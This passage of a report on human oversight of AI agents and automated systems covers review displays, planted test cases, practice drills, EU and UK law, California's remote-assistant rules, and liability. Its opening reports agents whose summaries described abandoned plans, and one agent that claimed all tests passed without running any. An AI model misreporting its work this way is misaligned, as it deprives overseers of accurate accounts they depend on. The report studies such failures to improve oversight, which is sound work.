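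The errors are more worrying than the low percentage, since a summary has to leave most things out. When agents departed from their plans, their summaries tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than what they had done. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log contained searches through the test files and no test run. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not reliably measure how common such claims are, because the model they used to check them was too lenient.

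Giving reviewers the full log creates a problem, because few will read it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested three ways of condensing a web-browsing agent's log. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged whether the agent's finished work was correct, using a flowchart of its steps, a text with links to screenshots, or a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

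| Display | Correct judgements | Correct judgements when the agent was wrong | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 57% | 39% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links | 63% | 52% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist | 77% | 65% | 525 seconds |

The checklist gave the best results but took about a third longer. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst.

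The researchers then built an improved checklist, linked it to the full record, and tested it on 12 other employees. With the checklist, people judged 37 of 48 results correctly, compared with 35 of 48 using the agent's ordinary record. They were slightly faster, but also more confident, especially when they were wrong. Those who accepted a wrong result rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.6 without it.

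One likely reason is that the researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own record, so any requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick. An independent check would have to compare the result with the website itself. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar problem with AI-written explanations, which did not improve accuracy and made people follow the AI's predictions more often, largely when the predictions were wrong.

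Independent tests have limits too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted fault that the supplied tests did not detect. For example, one program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

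In 65 of 71 such tasks, people did some checking beyond the supplied tests, but they produced evidence of the fault in only 35 and fixed it in 28. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that systems should point out which requirements the tests do not cover, but they have not tried this.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

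To reduce anchoring, the bank's clerk would also record her own view of a payment before the program showed her its fraud estimate. Radiologists in the Swedish screening trial did something similar when they read the highest-risk images before looking at the AI's marks.

The best-known experiment on this kind of friction, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), compared ordinary explanations of an AI's advice with three designs that force people to think. One design made people decide before they saw the advice. The three designs reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, but people disliked them. In their summary of these results, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) write in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that the designs that worked best were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

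People who record a judgement first can still learn from the AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people chose correctly 65.5% of the time by themselves and 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestion. This does not prove that deciding first helped, since they might have done as well seeing the suggestion immediately. But an employer that keeps both answers can see how often the AI's suggestions correct its staff and how often they mislead them.

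The extra thinking takes time. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared AI recommendations with "hypothesis-driven" support, which generally gives people evidence about the possible answers without recommending one. People took 48.5 seconds per decision with this support and 28.9 seconds with recommendations, and their accuracy did not differ significantly. Recommendations made people more inclined to give a positive answer than they were without AI, while hypothesis-driven support had no significant effect of this kind. At 20 extra seconds per decision, someone who decides 40 escalated cases a month spends 13 more minutes on them, but someone who answers 500 approval prompts a day spends almost three more hours.

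Friction can also backfire. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people who had to write their own answer before seeing the AI's found this too much effort. Writing an answer first did not reduce the harm from the AI's mistakes, and people relied on the AI more when they no longer had to do it. The paper recommends such friction only when the AI is not highly confident, and a system that escalates below a confidence threshold already selects those cases.

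Ghosh and colleagues tested friction on plans written by a language model, which is closer to the work of agents. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft, and planted an error in three of the plans. One group had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan, another considered what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. People who examined assumptions judged the work more accurately than those who considered changes, but not significantly more accurately than those with no extra questions. People rated the combination the most helpful, although it did not lead to the most accurate judgments.

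Even the advantage of examining assumptions is uncertain. An analysis that adjusts for differences between participants gives the group asked to examine assumptions lower odds of an accurate judgement than the group asked no questions. It also reverses the difference between tasks with and without errors, so the researchers may have miscoded the results.

Having reviewers decide before they see the agent's recommendation would do little for an approval prompt, because a developer cannot have a view on a command she has not seen. The measure is better suited to cases where an agent offers a choice between approaches. In Anthropic's farming trial, the agent usually stated its preference before the analyst took a position. The trial did not test having the agent lay out the options and wait for the analyst's view first.

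### Planted test cases

Airports have long tested security staff with threat image projection, which adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* gives three reasons for the method. People are more likely to miss a threat when threats are rare, so the added images keep them more alert. Staff also get regular feedback, which they almost never get from real threats, and managers can measure their performance.

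Preparing good test cases takes work. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection* (2020) cites a requirement for at least 1,000 images and 250 threat objects, presumably so that staff don't learn to recognise the fakes. It also cites research reporting that threat image projection improves vigilance and detection.

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in agents' work in the same way, and giving a reviewer who misses them a break, different work or more training. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, argue that such tests should become a standard way for organisations to manage risk. Their paper is also a proposal and reports no trial.

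With AI tools, researchers have mostly used planted errors to measure attention, as Anthropic did with its testers. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) added wrong suggestions to a code-completion tool, such as counting down where the program needed to count up. Among 55 students, those who more often accepted suggestions with a single keystroke also failed more of these checks (a correlation of 0.73). Part of this correlation is automatic, since someone who accepts every suggestion will accept the wrong ones too. Failing the checks was only weakly related to how well students completed the task, perhaps because they could correct a bad line later.

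Some evidence suggests that the feedback helps. Dissanayake and colleagues showed people their results after three tasks and then gave them three more. The share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better aimed and they interpreted the results better, though they did not check more often. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

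Alertness may also fade quickly. People fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a task the agent had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The second group had only six people, but if the pattern is real, a few planted cases every week would help more than an annual training day.

Managers could monitor reviewers' habits instead, which is cheaper. In the same study, people averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes where they did not. But speed is not always a sign of carelessness. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* found that first choices made in under two seconds were as accurate as those that took more than 20. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers may use the data to judge staff.

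Planted cases can also test the AI agent. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving an agent a task it cannot complete, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether it says so. An agent that invents a summary would probably also fail to escalate a real problem.

### How many planted cases are enough

Suppose the bank's clerk reviews 500 escalated payments a month. Her manager wants to know whether she detects 90% of frauds or has slipped to 70%, and adds $n$ planted frauds to her work. If the clerk misses each one with probability $m$, the chance that she misses no more than $c$ of them is

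$$P(X \le c) = \sum_{k=0}^{c} \binom{n}{k} m^k (1-m)^{n-k}.$$

A clerk who detects 90% has $m = 0.1$, and one who detects 70% has $m = 0.3$. The manager flags the clerk for a closer look if she misses more than $c$. The manager can wrongly flag a good clerk who had an unlucky month or overlook one who has slipped.

| Planted frauds a month | Manager flags the clerk if she misses | Chance of flagging a 90% clerk | Chance of overlooking a 70% clerk |
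|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 or more | 7% | 38% |
| 25 | 5 or more | 10% | 9% |
| 41 | 8 or more | 5% | 5% |

Twenty-five planted frauds a month is the smallest number that keeps both error rates below 10%. In a month of 20 working days, the clerk would get about five every four days, at random times, and learn the result after each one. At five minutes each, they would take about two hours a month and add 5% to her caseload.

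A single bad month is weak evidence that a clerk has slipped. A clerk whose detection rate stays at 90% still has a 71% chance of at least one false flag in a year. The manager could respond to a flag by planting another 25 cases and acting only if the clerk fails again. That would cut the chance of wrongly acting against a good clerk to about 1%, while still identifying 83% of clerks who had slipped.

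The manager also has to count the genuine payments the clerk refuses, because a clerk who refused everything would detect every planted fraud. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* makes the same distinction for airport staff, whose decisions have four possible outcomes, depending on whether the bag contains a threat and whether they report one.

The calculation assumes that the planted cases are equally difficult. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, between 8% and 75% of people fixed a hidden fault, depending on the task. A clerk could therefore seem to lose her skill because this month's frauds were harder. Giving several clerks the same cases would help to distinguish a loss of skill from a harder set of cases.

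Planted cases are hardest to use where people see few real ones. A specialist who gets 20 escalated cases a year would get 300 planted ones on this schedule, and could assume that almost any case was a test. With two planted cases a month, they would be more believable, but her employer would need about a year to notice that her performance had declined.

### Practice and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI, and that they rotate between different tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Separate practice is familiar from aviation and industrial plants, where Bainbridge recommended simulators for operators who seldom had to take over. There seem to be no published tests of practice schedules or rotation for people who supervise AI agents.

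Suppose a specialist used to decide 2,000 cases a year and now decides only the 20 that the AI system escalates. If she took back one in ten of the other 1,980, she would decide 198 more cases a year, or about four a week, and her employer would give up a tenth of the labour it had saved. To protect customers from her mistakes, the system could decide the same cases separately, and a colleague could examine any disagreement.

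This arrangement would also provide the up-to-date records of people's decisions that learning to defer depends on. If the routine cases were a random sample, it would expose some of the system's confident errors too. In the earlier example of 900 unreviewed payments with 45 errors, a clerk who decided a random 90 of them herself would see four or five of the errors on average.

Alternating between assisted and unassisted work may not be enough by itself to protect reviewers' skill. The Polish doctors in the colonoscopy study alternated, and their unaided detection rate still fell. However, other changes at the clinics may explain the fall, and nobody had designed the unaided days as training.

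Breaks are also of limited use. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers approved about five out of six planted commands, so a fully rested reviewer would still miss most of them. Sharing long tasks between several people has a further drawback, because each new reviewer has to work out what the agent has been doing.

The choice of reviewer may matter more. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the six people who rated themselves beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the hidden faults, while the seven who rated themselves advanced fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The groups were small, but the results suggest that employers should give reviewers practice in programming before practice in supervising agents.

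## What the law requires and who is held responsible

Employers can adopt measures like these voluntarily, but lawmakers have begun to set minimum standards for the people who oversee AI systems or answer their requests. The broadest are in the EU AI Act, a 2024 law whose main oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that score loan applicants or rank job candidates.

### What the EU AI Act requires

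Article 14 of the Act applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops a system. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies and interpret the output correctly. She must also be able to override the output, decide not to use the system, and stop it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar control. The provider has to make all this possible only "as appropriate and proportionate", so the duty varies with the system and its risks.

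The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and support them. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months.

These duties cover a reviewer's judgement, skill and authority, but they do little to ensure that a problem reaches her. Neither article requires a system to detect when it needs help and request it, or sets a deadline for someone to respond. A stop button is useful to a person who has already noticed the problem, so her role is to monitor the system ("on the loop") rather than to take part in its decisions ("in the loop").

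Article 14 names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. Awareness is a weak remedy. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew of security incidents approved actions carelessly more often than those who knew of none. Companies may also treat the duty to assign competent people as paperwork. A practitioner's article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough.

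The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must have verified it separately. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. Separate verification matters because one person's verdict can influence the other's. Suppose each person confirms 20% of false matches. If they judge independently, both will confirm only 4%. If the second person sees the first one's verdict and simply adopts it half the time, the figure rises to 12%.

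None of these duties applies yet. They were to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new start date at 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and at 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of such products.

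The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it leaves large exceptions. Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender could therefore keep using an old scoring program for years without meeting the oversight rules. The amendment also softened a separate duty to teach staff about AI. Employers must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy" but need not guarantee a particular level.

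Much escalation falls outside Article 14. The Act lists credit scoring as high-risk but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, so Article 14 would not cover the bank's payment-screening program even if the bank were in the EU. A coding agent is not high-risk in ordinary use, and cars come under separate vehicle legislation. Software that marks growths during a colonoscopy is probably high-risk because it is a medical device.

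A company cannot take an AI system out of the high-risk category by adding a person. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026, human involvement does not affect a system's classification because it does not change the system's purpose. The guidelines, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), are not binding, and guidance on how to comply with the requirements is still to come.

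### When a person's involvement counts

Adding a person makes much more difference under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

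That right in effect lets the affected person, rather than the machine, escalate a decision, so it can correct errors the system was confident about. But that person has to notice the error first. A loan applicant will notice a refusal, but a customer whose bank has released her savings to a swindler may not notice until the money is gone.

Article 22 covers only decisions made solely by machine, so a company has a reason to put a person at the end of the process even if that person decides nothing. Guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities endorsed in 2018 are meant to prevent this. They require meaningful human involvement "rather than just a token gesture", by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

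The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it gave her a score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret, adding that its clients made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case saw that, on this view, OQ would get no explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had made no decision, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

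According to the National Law Review, the Court rejected SCHUFA's argument and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. This rested on the finding that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases", quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

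So having a lender at the end of the process did not make the decision a human one. However, the judgment does not establish how carefully a loan officer must review a score. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, and that the harder question was whether a score is a decision.

As with approval prompts, a high rate of agreement with the machine does not prove carelessness. A careful loan officer differs from one who simply follows the score only if she would lend to the few low-scoring applicants who could repay. This is close to the tracking test for meaningful human control, and a court or regulator would have to look at individual cases to find out whether she would. The same reasoning might apply to a clerk who refuses nearly every payment that a program labels as fraud. But SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, and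 a delayed payment may not affect a customer seriously enough to fall under Article 22.

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which have been in force since February 2026. Companies may now make significant decisions automatically in most circumstances, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and allow them to respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

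UK law treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision resulted from profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The phrase therefore has firmer legal standing in the UK than in the EU. However, a decision with only token human review may be unlawful in the EU, while in the UK it is usually lawful as long as the company provides the safeguards.

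### California's rules for remote staff

California has more concrete rules for the people who help driverless vehicles. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted them on 28 April 2026, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* holds remote drivers and remote assistants to different standards.

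| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Performs some or all of the driving in real time | Gives the vehicle information, advice or a new task |
| State permit | Required | Not required |
| Driving licence | Valid for the past three years | Valid |
| Driving record | At most one violation point and no at-fault injury crash in three years; no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten | No specific requirement |
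| Training | Certified for each type of task | Certified for each type of request |
| Fatigue | Company must describe how it will limit fatigue | No specific requirement |

The lighter standards for assistants make sense if advising a car is less dangerous than driving it, but in Austin one word of advice sent a car past a loading school bus. California does require that assistants be able to bring a vehicle to a controlled stop and keep it there, which gives them some real authority.

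The rules also address complaints from emergency services. From 1 July 2026, a company that applies for or renews a permit to test driverless cars must certify that staff will answer its emergency telephone line within 30 seconds. Officials near a car must be able to reach staff just as quickly through its voice link, and whoever answers must be aware of that car's situation. When officials declare an area off limits, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

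The 30-second limit covers calls from emergency services, not requests from the cars. A company has to tell the department how it assigns requests and decides how many assistants it needs, but the rules on remote assistants set no maximum wait. In the earlier example of a surge, when a car waited 47 minutes for an answer, the company could still meet the 30-second standard if it had enough people answering emergency services' calls. However, it would have to file a monthly report of any cars that stopped in a traffic lane and needed a person to drive or retrieve them.

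### What seven companies would not disclose

No federal standard governs remote assistance for self-driving vehicles. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about it to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven replied, but none would disclose how often people help their vehicles. Most did give him figures on how long a signal takes to travel one way between a vehicle and an assistant.

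| Company | Typical delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo | 150 in the US, 250 abroad | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 | Not reported |
| Motional | 300 to the assistant, 80 back | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Markey's office argues that each company has in effect set its own safety limit. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. A delay of that size probably matters little to a stopped car.

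Waymo was the only company with a substantial share of assistants who had no US driving licence, because it requires those in the Philippines to hold a local one. Markey's office considers this unsafe, since traffic laws vary between countries. California's new rule requires assistants to have a "valid driver's license" but doesn't specify who must have issued it. The office also asked whether the assistant in the Austin case held a US licence. She worked in Michigan, so a foreign licence probably doesn't explain her mistake.

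The frequency of requests matters more than either of these differences, because it determines how much a fleet's safety depends on people. Suppose 3,000 cars each run 15 hours a day and assistants answer 99.9% of requests correctly. The assistants would give 45 wrong answers a day if each car asked for help once an hour, but three if each car asked once a day. An outsider who doesn't know the frequency can't tell whether a good safety record is due to the software or the assistants, or whether the company has enough assistants for a day with unusually many requests.

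A car that seldom asks for help may be competent or overconfident. A company can also reduce requests by making its cars less ready to ask, as Waymo in effect did for dark traffic lights after the San Francisco blackout. To judge who is in control, regulators would also need to know how long requests wait, how often the answer changes what the car does, and how often the answer is wrong. The measures that California's DMV highlights in its new reporting rules include system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, but not requests for assistance.

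Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Senator Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate and is working on a bill to regulate remote assistance. The companies may have commercial reasons for not publishing how often their vehicles use remote assistance, but they could tell a regulator in confidence.

### Green's case against oversight rules

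All these laws assume that people can oversee AI systems. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, disputed this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by machine, some required that officials keep the discretion to overrule an algorithm, and others required that human input be meaningful.

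Green's first objection is that, according to the research, people cannot reliably perform these functions. They defer to algorithms that are wrong and overrule ones that are right, and explanations do not dependably help. His second objection follows from the first. A government can adopt a flawed algorithm it could not otherwise defend if it promises that an official will check each decision. If the official cannot catch the errors, the promise makes the algorithm look legitimate without making it safer. It also lets the agency and the vendor shift blame to the official when something goes wrong.

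Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to show that using one is appropriate for that decision and produce evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review these justifications, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. Green calls this institutional oversight because it relies on an institution's advance decision instead of the alertness of whoever is on duty.

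To meet the evidence requirement, the Swedish screening programme could cite a randomised trial of radiologists and AI working together. A company that relied on approval prompts would have to explain why its staff would do better than Anthropic's testers, who stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their work. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act give providers and deployers duties of their own, which moves some way towards Green's position, but neither article expressly requires them to test whether overseers catch errors.

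One reply is that Green's standard could protect bad human decisions. Suppose officials working alone decide 80% of benefit claims correctly, while an algorithm checked by an official gets 88% right, even though she catches hardly any of its mistakes. A rule that blocked the algorithm because the checking does not work would leave claimants worse off. But the agency should then defend the algorithm on its accuracy and not present the official as the safeguard. It would also still need another way to deal with the 12% of claims decided wrongly.

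Another reply is that people in the loop can do more than correct errors. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), list several other roles, such as giving reasons for a decision, slowing a process down and respecting the dignity of the people affected. A claimant may want an official to hear her case even if that seldom changes the result. This reply weakens Green's objection where a law has such a purpose, but it does not help a company that has promised its human reviewers will prevent accidents. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state clearly which role they expect a person to play.

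Green wrote about governments. Private companies do not normally need public approval for their software, but a regulator could still ask them for the same evidence. It would have to ask repeatedly, because a test of one model and one group of reviewers may reveal little about later models and reviewers.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the pattern of blame that worries Green. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the legal and moral blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

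Elish developed the idea from accidents including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France 447. In both, public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes, although the operators had received confusing information from machines that other people had designed. Elish argues that people tend to hold the last person who touched the controls responsible, even when control was spread across a system. She does not claim that the operators did nothing wrong.

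The idea can be hard to apply, as the death of Elaine Herzberg shows. An Uber test car struck and killed her in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's safety driver had been looking at her phone. The NTSB blamed the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber's safety planning and its failure to guard against complacent drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and only the driver faced criminal charges. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was not just a scapegoat, because she could have done her duty and didn't. But Uber had given her the kind of monotonous job that Bainbridge had warned about decades earlier.

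Whether a remote assistant who gives a wrong answer is in a moral crumple zone depends on what she could see and do. If the video was clear, the question was plain and she had time to look, she was responsible for the mistake in the ordinary sense. If the image was out of date, or she was hurrying to meet a target for handling time, much of the responsibility belongs to the people who designed her job. In either case, someone else decided that the car could move off based on one person's answer. Investigators have not yet established which description fits the Austin incident.

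One mistake is poor evidence of carelessness. If an assistant answers 300 requests in a shift and has a 99.9% chance of getting each one right, she has about a 26% chance of making at least one mistake. Waymo's policy of retraining assistants after any mistake may be a sensible precaution, but if the company treated each mistake as a personal failing, it would eventually blame almost every assistant.

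### Worker, operator or manufacturer

The law can hold the assistant, her employer or the vehicle's manufacturer liable for such an error. The assistant is usually the worst choice, because she can rarely pay for a serious injury and cannot improve the camera, the wording of the question or the staffing. Heavy penalties might also make her answers worse. If she fears punishment for sending a car past a school bus but not for leaving it in the road, she has a reason to keep it stopped whenever she is unsure, even if an ambulance is behind it. Individual liability makes most sense for recklessness or deliberate harm.

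An employer normally has to pay for harm that its staff negligently cause at work. This is fairer to the worker and puts the cost on the organisation that sets her training, workload and targets. A company may be able to reduce this liability by hiring assistants through a contractor.

Manufacturers are liable for defects in their products. A car that moves off after a single doubtful answer from a human assistant, even though its own sensors suggest danger, might count as defective even if the assistant was careless. New EU rules extend this liability by treating software as a product. They apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent.

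California concentrates responsibility on the manufacturer, which it defines to include a company that fits self-driving technology to vehicles made by others. When a car breaks a traffic law in autonomous mode, the police send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. The California DMV can also suspend or revoke the manufacturer's testing permit if an act or omission by one of the manufacturer's employees or contractors makes its vehicles unreasonably dangerous, so outsourcing the assistants would not protect it. These are regulatory penalties, and a victim seeking compensation still has to rely on ordinary liability law.

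Waymo develops its driving system and runs a taxi service, so the operator and manufacturer are largely the same company. If a taxi firm bought its cars from one company and hired its assistants from another, each of the three could blame the others, much as SCHUFA pointed to its clients. Holding one company responsible spares the victim that dispute, and the company can recover part of the cost from its suppliers under its contracts.

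Who pays for harm also affects whether anyone fixes its cause. Suppose a better video display would cost $1.5 million and prevent $2 million of harm. A company that has to pay for all the harm will buy the display. If it expects to pay for only 60%, because the rest will be blamed on individual assistants or on nobody, the display would save it only $1.2 million, so it has no financial reason to buy it.
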